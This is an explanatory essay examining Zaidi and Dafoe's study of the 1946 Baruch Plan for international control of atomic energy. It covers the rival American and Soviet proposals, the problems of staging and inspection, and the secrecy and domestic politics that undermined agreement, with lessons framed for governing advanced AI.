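# Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan and its lessons for controlling AI

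## What did the study examine, and what was the Baruch Plan?

The Baruch Plan was the official American proposal of June 1946 to place atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would give up its atomic bombs once that authority was working. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, presented the plan to the United Nations ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, when the United States was still the only country with atomic weapons. The Soviet Union responded with its own plan. Neither side moved far from its opening position, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

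In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), historian Waqar Zaidi and political scientist Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about other dangerous technologies, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published their working paper. They start from the hope that powerful people might put their narrower interests aside when a technology is so dangerous that nearly everyone gains from cooperation. They ask whether such people would actually do so when faced with the decision.

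### The study and its sources

"International control" was the term used at the time for regulating atomic weapons, and the science, materials and plants behind them, by treaty or through an international body. Governments have also created or considered international regimes for aviation, chemical weapons and telecommunications. Zaidi and Dafoe prefer the atomic case because people recognized the bomb as a powerful technology as soon as they heard of it, and many, including many in government, thought it might end civilization. The science was also complex and moving fast, and rival states were already racing. Most importantly, influential people in the only government that had the weapon seriously considered giving it up, which is rare. Zaidi and Dafoe also list many ways in which atomic energy differs from AI.

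The paper is a synthesis that draws on some government documents but mostly on historians' books, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, which Zaidi and Dafoe call the "single most detailed and reliable source". They acknowledge that historians have written much more about American atomic policy than about Soviet policy. As a result, the paper describes how individual American officials quarrelled and changed their minds, but presents the Soviet side mostly through Stalin.

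Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode as a single observation. One large shock could have changed the outcome, so the failure of the talks is weak evidence by itself. They therefore draw their lessons from how officials took in information, formed beliefs and chose strategies during the episode. They list nine lessons in the introduction, each with a supporting historical case, and add a tenth, on preventive war, in the body of the paper.

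### From Bohr's appeals to the Soviet bomb

The main events run as follows.

- **May and August 1944:** The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urges first Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union about atomic energy.
- **July and August 1945:** The United States tests the first atomic bomb and then destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- **December 1945:** The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers, meeting in Moscow, propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy.
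- **24 January 1946:** The General Assembly creates the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC).
- **March 1946:** A State Department committee delivers the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and President Truman appoints Baruch.
- **14 and 19 June 1946:** Baruch and then the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, present their plans to the UNAEC.
- **30 December 1946:** The UNAEC votes on a report that contains Baruch's proposals.
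- **29 August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.

Over the first two years the proposals grew more detailed. Bohr's memorandum for Roosevelt, dated July 1944, was more a warning than a plan. It asked for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security", but didn't explain how any of this would work. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior administrators of American wartime science, sent a memo to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. They thought other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted scientific information to flow freely, with only manufacturing and military details kept secret, and an international organization to carry out inspections.

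Bush went further in November 1945 with the first of these proposals to stress stages, the order in which each side would give up information, plants and weapons. First, a UN agency would spread basic scientific information and give scientists access to one another's basic research. Next, the UN would set up an inspection system, and the parties would gradually exchange information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after these steps. In December, a committee under two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, adopted Bush's plan but made one important change, allowing the parties to start a new stage before they had completed the last one. Secretary of State James Byrnes took the revised plan to Moscow.

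The Soviets were more willing than Byrnes had expected. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they accepted the American proposal for a commission but insisted that it answer to the Security Council on security matters. This mattered a great deal because the General Assembly decided by majority, and most of its members were closer to Washington than to Moscow, while each of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) had a veto and could block a decision alone. Baruch later staked his plan on removing that veto.

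### Ownership in place of inspection

Earlier American proposals relied on inspection to catch cheats. In early 1946, a board of five consultants concluded after more than seven weeks' work that inspection could not be relied on to catch them. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the board. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, provided the expertise in physics and did most of the drafting. The other three members were business executives. The board reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, whose members included Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project.

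Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, noted that peaceful and military programs follow nearly the same path from the mine to the finished fuel, so an inspector at a national plant has to work out what the owners intend. That takes a great many inspectors. They cited an estimate of 300 for one diffusion plant, a factory that separates uranium isotopes, and doubted that good scientists would want such dreary work. Foreigners asking questions in mines and factories would cause friction everywhere. Governments that suspected their neighbors would also have a strong reason to start secret programs of their own.

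The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments altogether. An Atomic Development Authority (ADA), set up under the United Nations, would mine the world's uranium and thorium, own the refineries, and build and run the plants that make material for bombs. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Any uranium mine the ADA did not run would be a violation, whatever its owner intended to do with the ore, so nobody would have to judge motives. The consultants thought the job was manageable because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, which limits what the ADA would have to watch.

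Governments and private firms would keep the rest of the field, including ordinary research and, in time, power reactors using "denatured" fuel leased from the ADA. Denaturing meant mixing nuclear fuel with another isotope so that it would run a reactor but not make a bomb. The consultants admitted that a country with enough engineering skill could reverse this, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge their reliance on denaturing misguided.

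The consultants also planned for failure by having the ADA spread its plants and stockpiles across several countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the other countries would have similar ones.

They were much less definite about timing. The ADA had to begin with raw materials, because everything else depended on them. The United States would release its knowledge in steps, ending with how to build the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first step, releasing the information needed for the UN talks, might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year program by as much as a year. The committee said that American factories would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but refused to say which.

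### What Baruch changed

Truman asked Baruch to lead the American side at the UN the day Acheson's committee sent in its report. Baruch wanted his own proposal, but he kept the ADA and most of the structure around it. The table compares his plan with the consultants' report and the Soviet counterproposal.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report (March 1946) | Baruch Plan (14 June 1946) | Gromyko Plan (19 June 1946) |
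|---|---|---|---|
| **Mines** | The ADA does all uranium and thorium mining and owns the refineries | The ADA has "dominion" over supplies; the form of control stays open | No international owner |
| **Dangerous plants** | The ADA owns and runs them | The ADA manages them and owns what they produce | No international owner |
| **Inspection** | A support to ownership, mainly to find illicit mining | Much the same, with guaranteed access for ADA staff | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
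| **Punishment** | No provision | The treaty fixes swift and certain penalties | Each state punishes violators under its own laws |
| **Veto** | No provision | No veto to shield violators | The veto stays |
| **American bombs** | The United States gives them up at a later stage, with no date | Production stops and the treaty disposes of existing bombs once controls and penalties are in force | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |

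Baruch's clearest addition was punishment. According to the Department of Energy, the consultants had deliberately not mentioned enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. In his speech, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch named five offenses: illegally possessing or using a bomb, illegally possessing or separating bomb material, seizing ADA property, interfering with the ADA's work, and running dangerous projects without its license. He left the penalties for the nations to set.

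The second addition followed from the first. If a permanent member of the Security Council broke the treaty, it could veto its own punishment, so Baruch demanded that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He limited this demand to atomic energy.

Baruch was also more explicit than the consultants about the bombs. The United States would stop making them, dispose of those it had and give the ADA full information on how to produce atomic energy, but only after the nations had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violating it.

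Zaidi and Dafoe's summary of the plan goes further than Baruch's speech in two places. They write that he shifted responsibility for mining and refining to private industry. Baruch proposed that the ADA bring uranium and thorium under its dominion, with the pattern of control depending on geology and economics, and that it interfere as little as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. This loosened the consultants' rule that the ADA would do all the mining and left room for companies, but it did not hand them the mines. Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a survey of Soviet resources as the plan's first step. Baruch did want an early survey, but it was to cover the whole world's uranium and thorium. The consultants had also put raw materials first, so the order of stages, and any advantage it gave the United States, did not originate with Baruch.

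Gromyko reversed the American sequence, putting the ban before the system of control. His three-page text survives as the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Under it, the parties would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, destroy those they had, and treat any violation as a crime against humanity. Gromyko also proposed two committees under the Security Council, one to organize the exchange of atomic information and the other to see that states kept the agreement.

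The Soviet position shifted slightly. At the end of July, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported, Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, though he still thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. Drawing on Stalin's papers, the historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that in November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, all within the Security Council system. Stalin approved the proposal, under which any punishment would still have been subject to the veto.

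### The vote of December 1946

On 30 December 1946, the UNAEC voted to adopt a report to the Security Council, not a treaty. The report recommended the main features of Baruch's plan, including the rule against vetoes. Peter Kihss (1946), who covered the meeting for the New York Herald Tribune, recorded ten votes in favor, from the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands, and none against. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

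Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, which is a mistake. Kihss and Holloway both place it in the UNAEC, and the numbers point the same way. When the UN Security Council discussed the report afterwards, its record listed eleven member delegations, too few for a count of ten in favor and two abstaining. (The Department of Energy also dates the vote a day late, to 31 December, the date of the letter that carried the report to the Council.)

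Zaidi and Dafoe wrongly call the two abstentions an effective veto, because the UNAEC's report went forward despite them. The obstacle was the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did hold a veto. In March 1947 the Council asked the UNAEC for a second report, and the plan never took effect.

Zaidi and Dafoe's main finding is that radical schemes for international control can win wide support, even from skeptics, but the support is weak and may not last. Technical experts can strengthen it, while muddled policymaking, secrecy and worries about security can undermine it.

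## Why does the study think agreement was out of reach?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the talks "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Two obstacles were inherent in the problem, since any order of stages favored one side and inspection was dangerous to the country being inspected. Neither government wanted a deal badly enough, and their relations were worsening over many other issues. Zaidi and Dafoe also write that these causes fed one another, so "overdetermined" slightly overstates how independent the causes were. For example, if Stalin refused inspectors because inspection was dangerous, the danger and his refusal should be counted as a single cause.

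### Who is exposed if the deal breaks down

The United States had bombs and factories to give up, while the Soviet Union mostly had information. The two sides could not exchange these all at once, so at some point one would have given more than it had received, and the other could then walk away.

Neither the consultants nor Baruch set a timetable beyond starting with raw materials. In *The Baruch Plan*, a 1972 study for the Congressional Research Service, Leneice Wu traced how American officials thought about the later steps. One can work out from her account and the original texts roughly where a breakdown would have left each side.

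| Breakdown comes | The Soviet Union has given | The United States has given | Where that leaves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the talks | Little | Theoretical information needed to negotiate | The Soviet program may gain up to a year; the United States keeps its bombs, plants and practical know-how |
| After the survey of raw materials | The size and location of its uranium and thorium deposits, and access for foreign surveyors | The same facts about its own deposits | The United States can still make bombs and knows more about how fast the Soviet Union could |
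| After the ADA takes over the plants | Access for inspectors, and any plants it has | Ownership of its plants, and the knowledge of how to run them | The working plants still stand on American soil |
| After the United States disposes of its bombs | Its bomb program | The bombs, and how to make them | The United States has the experienced engineers; the Soviet Union has the larger army |

American officials wanted the plan carried out in stages. According to Wu, Acheson saw the early stages as a test of whether other countries would cooperate, and he wanted the United States to keep its lead in case an unrelated quarrel wrecked the scheme. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. If the Americans gave up the bomb in a single step, the Soviets would gain the advantage. The consultants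 preferred to leave stages out of their report, because including them implied distrust, and added the section only when Acheson's committee insisted. In July 1946, Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought the Soviets would never accept such an order. In a letter to Truman that month, which Zaidi and Dafoe quote, he wrote that Moscow's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Washington had a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Yet it was asking the Soviets to show both cards at once, after which the Americans would decide "whether we want to continue to play the game".

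The letter became public in September. On 2 October, Baruch told a press conference that Wallace's account of his plan was "misinformation or complete distortion", according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Baruch had a point about one of the bargaining cards, since his plan did not ask the Soviets to open their laboratories first. But Wallace was right about the uranium, which was probably the more valuable card. American officials badly underestimated how much good uranium the Soviet Union could get, and a survey would have corrected them. Wallace also conceded that Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up in atomic weapons, but he still urged an accord, according to *Wallace Again*, a newspaper report from that September.

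The Soviet plan had the same flaw in reverse because it put the ban before the controls. Wu notes that the Soviets acknowledged there could be no guarantee of a second agreement to set up the controls. If they had refused that agreement once the ban was in force, the Americans would have given up their weapons without learning anything about the Soviet program.

The UNAEC never resolved this. Its members could not even agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. The Americans wanted to dismantle the bombs and use the nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes under international control, since the fuel was the real danger. The Soviets refused to discuss controlling the fuel separately from destroying the weapons. The UNAEC's last report, in 1948, repeated the wording on stages from its first.

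### Why inspection could not close the gap

Each side could have used inspection to check on the other before moving to the next stage, but Zaidi and Dafoe argue that inspection faced its own obstacle, the transparency-security trade-off. They take the idea from the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whose *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) models two states, one that might arm in secret and one that wants to check whether it has.

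The first part of the model sets a minimum. A state tempted to cheat will keep an agreement only if it stands to lose more by cheating than it stands to gain. In symbols, it complies when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side represents the incentive to cheat. λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, W is the state's expected payoff once it has the weapon, V is its expected payoff after punishment, k is the cost of the work, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side represents what the state risks by cheating. S is the benefit the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and τ is the chance that the other side detects secret work before it succeeds. Better inspection raises τ, so some minimum level of inspection makes cheating not worthwhile.

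The second part sets a maximum on how much inspection a state can safely allow. Inspectors who look for bombs also see air defenses, factories and weak points. The more they see, the better the inspecting state would do in a war or an arms race, and past some level it would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose deterring cheating requires at least an 80 percent chance of detection, but any inspection good enough to give more than 60 percent would show an enemy where to strike. Then no level of inspection would satisfy both sides, so they could not reach an agreement.

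Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection revealed nothing else of military use, the two states could always agree on enough of it, however strong the temptation to cheat. Agreement is harder when a weapon is small, quick to make or easy to mistake for something civilian. It is also harder in a closed country, where the sites that inspectors must visit hold many other secrets.

The record of the UN talks shows a similar gap. According to Wu, the UNAEC majority wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access throughout every member's territory, partly to find undeclared plants. The Soviets offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but they refused to let inspectors stay in the country permanently and offered almost nothing to deal with secret plants.

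Coe and Vaynman did not study the Baruch Plan. Their Cold War evidence starts with a CIA report from 1951, and Zaidi and Dafoe themselves apply the theory to 1946. Coe and Vaynman's later cases also suggest that the obstacle can shrink. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded in the following decade, once satellites could count missile silos without anyone entering the country. In the 1980s, negotiators on intermediate-range missiles gave up "anytime anywhere" inspections, which both sides had come to fear, and agreed to monitor a missile plant with a sensor that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

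The consultants of 1946 had tried something similar by handing dangerous work to the ADA. Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral third party can in principle avoid the trade-off if both sides trust it to be impartial and to keep what it sees secret. The Soviets did not trust the ADA. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, as expecting any such body to be "in reality, probably… American".

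### The failure of denaturing

The consultants' other idea for reducing the need for inspection was a technical one called denaturing, a treatment meant to make reactor fuel useless for bombs. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that states want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. Denaturing seemed to offer a clear way to separate the two.

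Denaturing relied on isotopes of one element behaving almost identically in chemical reactions, so a country could not remove the added isotope with ordinary chemistry and would have to build an isotope separation plant. The consultants thought such a plant would be smaller than the wartime ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford but would still take a large effort. They also warned that new discoveries might make denatured fuel usable in weapons. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, other scientists and General Groves attacked the idea soon after the report became public, and its weakness was plausibly foreseeable at the time.

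Zaidi and Dafoe go too far when they say in a footnote that denaturing is not technically possible. It works up to a point for uranium, and most power reactors today run on uranium too dilute for a bomb. But a country with an enrichment plant can undo the dilution, so someone still has to look for enrichment plants. Denaturing works less well for plutonium, because even a mixture with a large share of the unwanted isotope can explode. Denaturing could therefore slow down a country that wanted a bomb, but it could not replace the inspectors the Soviets did not want.

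### What the Americans stood to lose

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that enough people in Washington would have wanted an agreement even if the scheme had been better. The military had few troops left in Europe and saw the bomb as the main defense against a Soviet invasion. Groves held that the country could give up the bomb only once there was an enforceable ban on war, which he and other opponents largely thought impossible. Others expected the nuclear monopoly to give the United States diplomatic leverage while it lasted. Few officials looked more than a decade ahead, and they expected the country to keep its lead for that long. Baruch's team supported control only on terms that required no substantial American compromise. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the administration had lost any hope of an agreement by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda.

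Negotiating also carried risks for the United States. Washington was secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and talks might have exposed that effort or revealed how few bombs the country had. In 1946 Soviet engineers were struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale, so even modest technical disclosures could have helped them. Talks could also strain relations with allies. Byrnes had offended the British, and the French even more, by bargaining directly with Moscow in late 1945.

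By then relations were worsening over Poland, Romania and Germany, and later over Iran. Truman's cancellation of wartime aid may have hardened Soviet attitudes, and the discovery of Soviet atomic espionage damaged American trust, although historians disagree about how much it changed policy. Of the possible causes, poor relations are the least likely to have been enough to prevent agreement on their own. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have achieved arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, and the Cold War treaties that Coe and Vaynman examine were between enemies.

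### What Stalin wanted

Zaidi and Dafoe have a stronger case about Stalin. They write that he committed fully to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He did not seem to fear an arms race, because he believed he could catch up or make do with larger conventional forces. He saw "scientific exchange" as a way to extract American knowledge, and he opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil. Inspectors could have found his atomic sites and so helped the Americans attack them, and openness might have weakened the regime at home.

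The Soviet documents that David Holloway discusses for the Wilson Center support most of this but complicate the part about inspectors. On 12 October 1946 Skobel'tsyn complained to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who ran the bomb program, that the Soviet delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He argued that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to reject verification altogether. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. When he approved Molotov's proposal for inspection bodies in November, he commented only that inspection of arms reductions should be separate from inspection of atomic energy, since the first would be temporary and the second permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe leave these exchanges out of their account of Stalin's motives.

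Stalin was willing to endorse inspection on paper, but it is unclear whether he would have let inspectors into a Soviet plant. The timing suggests that Molotov made his proposal because the Americans were attacking the Soviet plan for not addressing control. Holloway concludes from the cables that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but he cautions that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had begun a crash program to build the bomb and wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, so it made sense to criticize Baruch's plan while offering a reasoned alternative. The Soviet position had changed little two years later. A draft directive of November 1948 dismissed a proposed system of production quotas as useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

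Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Holloway quotes him, as do Zaidi and Dafoe. The recollection is late and comes from an interested party. Gromyko also said that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If so, Stalin refused partly because of how he read the Americans, just as Truman refused because of how he read the Soviets. The Americans never offered to disarm early, so the documents cannot show what Stalin would have done if they had.

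### What would have had to be different

Zaidi and Dafoe list five changes that might have produced an agreement:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior place in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in the fall of 1945 and more accommodating men succeed him.
- The two powers have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are equal in both conventional and atomic strength, which makes a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
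- Their leaders care far more about the long-term danger of an arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet program by force or threats.

These "distant counterfactuals", as Zaidi and Dafoe call them, are not equally distant. Stalin could have died of a single illness, whereas equality of arms would have required a different world war. The possibility of his death puts their argument that failure was "overdetermined" in tension with their introduction's warning that a single large shock could have changed the outcome. The two claims are consistent if "overdetermined" means only that better staff work and clearer memos would not have been enough. That narrower claim has good evidence behind it, but it leaves open what a different Soviet leader might have done.

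Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests two possibilities that the list omits. One is monitoring from a distance, which later made agreements on missiles possible, although small atomic workshops would have been harder to monitor by satellite. The other is a less ambitious goal, such as a limit of a hundred warheads instead of zero. A higher limit needs less inspection because one hidden bomb matters less when everyone already has many. In 1946, however, such a limit would have meant accepting a Soviet bomb, which the Americans were trying to prevent.

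### Why the United States did not attack

Some people did propose using or threatening force against the Soviet Union. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay argued for using force before the Soviets had the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually associated with pacifism, also called for the United States to threaten war.

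After Wallace's letter became public, the Secretaries of War and the Navy wrote to Truman that they knew of no responsible officer who had ever suggested attacking Russia, as the New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *U.S. Foreign Policy* (1946). Their denial shows at least that the administration could not openly defend preventive war.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war, and some policymakers thought an unprovoked strike contrary to American principles. Many officials were confident of the American lead and believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union. An attack on a few sites would probably have started a general war in which the Red Army overran Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate millions of Soviet deaths and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies, but admit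 they have no clear source for these figures. The United States also lacked the means. It had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, had trouble assembling and delivering them, and did not know where the important targets were.

The Americans lacked exactly the information that inspectors would have gathered, so the Soviets had good reason to fear inspection, whatever their other motives.

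Zaidi and Dafoe's evidence on preventive war contains an error. They write that Truman briefly considered a strike in 1953, after hearing of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test. But Truman left office on 20 January 1953, and the Soviet Union did not test a thermonuclear device until that August, when Dwight Eisenhower was president. Their own overview dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb even later, to November 1955. The supposed 1953 episode therefore does not support their suggestion that, with better intelligence and in favorable circumstances, Truman might have considered a strike before the Soviet atomic test of 1949.

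## How did secrecy, domestic politics and Baruch affect the attempt?

Before American officials could bargain with the Soviet Union, they had to agree among themselves, and they never fully did. Even so, they got surprisingly far. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, no other weapon of the 1940s attracted such far-reaching proposals, and the United Nations Charter bound its members much less tightly than these proposals would have.

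### How control became American policy

In late 1945 many Americans, inside government and out, expected the next major war to be atomic and to kill millions of people. Ordinary diplomacy had failed to prevent the war they had just come through, which made drastic remedies more acceptable. Governments were already setting up the United Nations and the Bretton Woods system for managing the world economy, so another international body did not seem far-fetched. People also hoped atomic energy would bring cheap electricity and new medicines, so most proponents of control wanted to manage the technology rather than ban it. The scientists who had built the bomb used their new prestige to support international control.

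The Acheson-Lilienthal Report drew on several of these groups. Lilienthal was a liberal New Dealer, Acheson had the support of much of the State Department, and Oppenheimer had the support of the scientists. Secretary of State Byrnes had been less successful at building support in late 1945, when he excluded powerful and skeptical congressmen from his atomic diplomacy. They felt slighted and undermined it.

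Individual supporters were unreliable too. In December 1944 Stimson, the Secretary of War, advised Roosevelt to give the Soviets no atomic information without a "real quid pro quo", such as freer government at home. By June 1945 he would also have accepted international control or a settlement in Eastern Europe in return. In July he wanted to force the Soviets to liberalize before any cooperation. By September he had dropped that demand and proposed a simple covenant, under which the Soviets would not build a bomb and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. He had no plan for safeguards, and some who heard him present the idea to the Cabinet thought he wanted to hand over the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that Stimson took up international control partly because he was about to retire and could leave a legacy at little personal risk. They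 also report a simpler reason, that he had grown more afraid of the bomb and less hopeful of Soviet concessions.

Byrnes had expected the bomb to strengthen his position against Molotov in London in September 1945. When it did not, he turned to cooperation. He set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and away from Congress. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Byrnes had been demoted in December 1945 and that the committee was among his final acts. But their appendix lists him as in office until January 1947, so he is a poor example of an official acting boldly shortly before leaving office.

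### Support from realists

Zaidi and Dafoe use "realist" for policymakers who think in terms of power and put national interest first. Realists were a minority of the influential supporters of control, but they held senior posts, and control could hardly have become policy over their objections. Some wanted to be seen responding to public fear of the bomb, and calculated that they could blame Moscow if the talks failed. Others thought Baruch's terms safe enough for the United States to offer. Holding talks could achieve most of these aims even without an agreement.

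American leaders' support for international control was easy to lose. Truman was interested enough in early 1946 to let his officials prepare a proposal, but by mid-year he had decided that concessions would not work against an aggressive Soviet foreign policy. In February, George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, had argued in his "Long Telegram" that cooperation was futile. In May, Time reported that Washington meant to "wait & see", and that officials thought the American bomb was one restraint on the Soviet Union. Committed supporters eventually gave up too. By mid-1947, Oppenheimer was asking Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from the talks.

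### Groves and the twenty-year forecast

Realists could be lukewarm about international control because they expected the American monopoly to last. From November 1945 General Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. According to the Atomic Archive, Bush and Conant had told Stimson in a September 1944 memo to expect rivals to catch up in three or four years. The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima and almost five after the memo, so Bush and Conant's estimate was slightly too short and Groves's was about sixteen years too long.

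Groves's forecast of a long atomic monopoly prevailed largely because he controlled the information needed to challenge it. He had divided the Manhattan Project into compartments, so that people learned only what their work required. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard believed that the Soviets could get good uranium, but in late 1944 and early 1945 the secrecy rules kept them from pressing the point. Groves's confidence also rested on the secret effort to buy up the world's ore. In December 1945 he claimed that the purchasing trust controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output and 65 percent of its thorium supply. He would not discuss the purchases openly, so most people who heard the forecast could not examine the assumption behind it. He could answer critics that they did not know what he knew. The historian Michael Gordin, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, thinks the public believed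 Groves because it expected him to hold the most secrets. Truman's belief in a long monopoly also came from Groves.

Some of the evidence against Groves was not secret, so secrecy explains only part of this. Zaidi and Dafoe credit Carl Shulman with a rough calculation that Soviet economic output in 1946 was about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Spread over four years, a project of that cost would have taken less than 2 percent of annual output. That was a heavy burden for a ruined country, but a dictator could impose it. Many officials simply thought Soviet industry was too backward. In 1948 Groves was still calling the comparison with America an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation".

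Secrecy also confused the American military about its own weapons. In January 1946 the Joint War Plans Committee drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities with 98 atomic bombs and keep another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the total of 196 in one place as the number the plan required and in another as the number the planners assumed the Air Corps had. The first would not by itself show confusion, because planners can ask for weapons they know do not exist. General Curtis LeMay provided better evidence in 1946, when he complained that the air force could not plan properly because it did not know how many bombs there were or what they were like. None of the bases in the plan had the pits needed to load atomic bombs onto aircraft. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few bombs the country had. Battle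 (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, also finds a clear gap between what policymakers and war planners expected and what the nuclear program could deliver.

Groves was inconsistent about secrecy. In August 1945 he backed the publication of the Smyth Report, an official account of how the United States had built the bomb, to justify the project's cost and set limits on what people could discuss in public. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets, but their secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Szilard, Lilienthal and Henry Wallace normally opposed secrecy, but they attacked the report for revealing too much because they wanted to discredit military management of atomic energy.

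### The polls and the spy scare

In a September 1945 poll, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, and about 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. If the same people answered both questions, at least 60 percent held both opinions. A person can consistently oppose sharing a secret and expect others to discover it, but these opinions gave politicians little guidance. In October, 67 percent wanted the major powers, including Russia, to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 percent supported control through the UN Security Council.

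Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let any country build a bomb. Scientists kept explaining, with little success, that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was industrial. By October 1947, about 60 percent of people in one survey thought Russia was already making bombs in quantity. Zaidi and Dafoe call the public and Groves comparably mistaken, the public for underestimating how long the Soviets would need and Groves for overestimating it. This is generous to Groves, since the first Soviet test came less than two years after the survey.

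Fear of losing the atomic secret became acute in February 1946, when the columnist Drew Pearson revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada. In *Liminal 1946* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that Groves leaked the story to damage the opponents of secrecy, although Groves did not think the ring had learned anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe are less sure and say the leak may have come from the FBI or the Justice Department. The story increased support for military control of atomic energy. Some scientists also became less willing to speak up for international control, as rumors spread that a congressional committee would investigate security at Oak Ridge.

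### The scientists and the Atomic Energy Act

The scientists' campaign went well at first. Between October and December 1945, about thirty of them went to Washington, where they lobbied, gave interviews and wrote articles. They first opposed the May-Johnson Bill, which the War Department had largely drafted and which would have given the military control of domestic atomic energy. The bill stalled, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that proposed a civilian commission and a freer exchange of information.

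Oppenheimer's part in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was the scientists' other success. Zaidi and Dafoe say that his colleagues on the board knew little or nothing about how atomic energy worked. This overstates their ignorance, since Wu notes that Harry Winne, one of the business executives, had taken part in the Manhattan Project. But Oppenheimer had to teach the others most of the physics.

In April 1946, after the spy scare, senators amended the McMahon Bill to add a committee that gave the military a formal voice and to create a category of secret information called "restricted data". The House added FBI investigations of everyone with access to it, and raised the maximum penalty for espionage to death. Truman signed the result, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The act forbade Americans to exchange industrial atomic information with other countries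 until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Any future treaty on international control would override the act. Wu thinks that this clause and the civilian commission may have reassured foreign governments, but that the secrecy rules may have made them doubt American promises to give up the monopoly.

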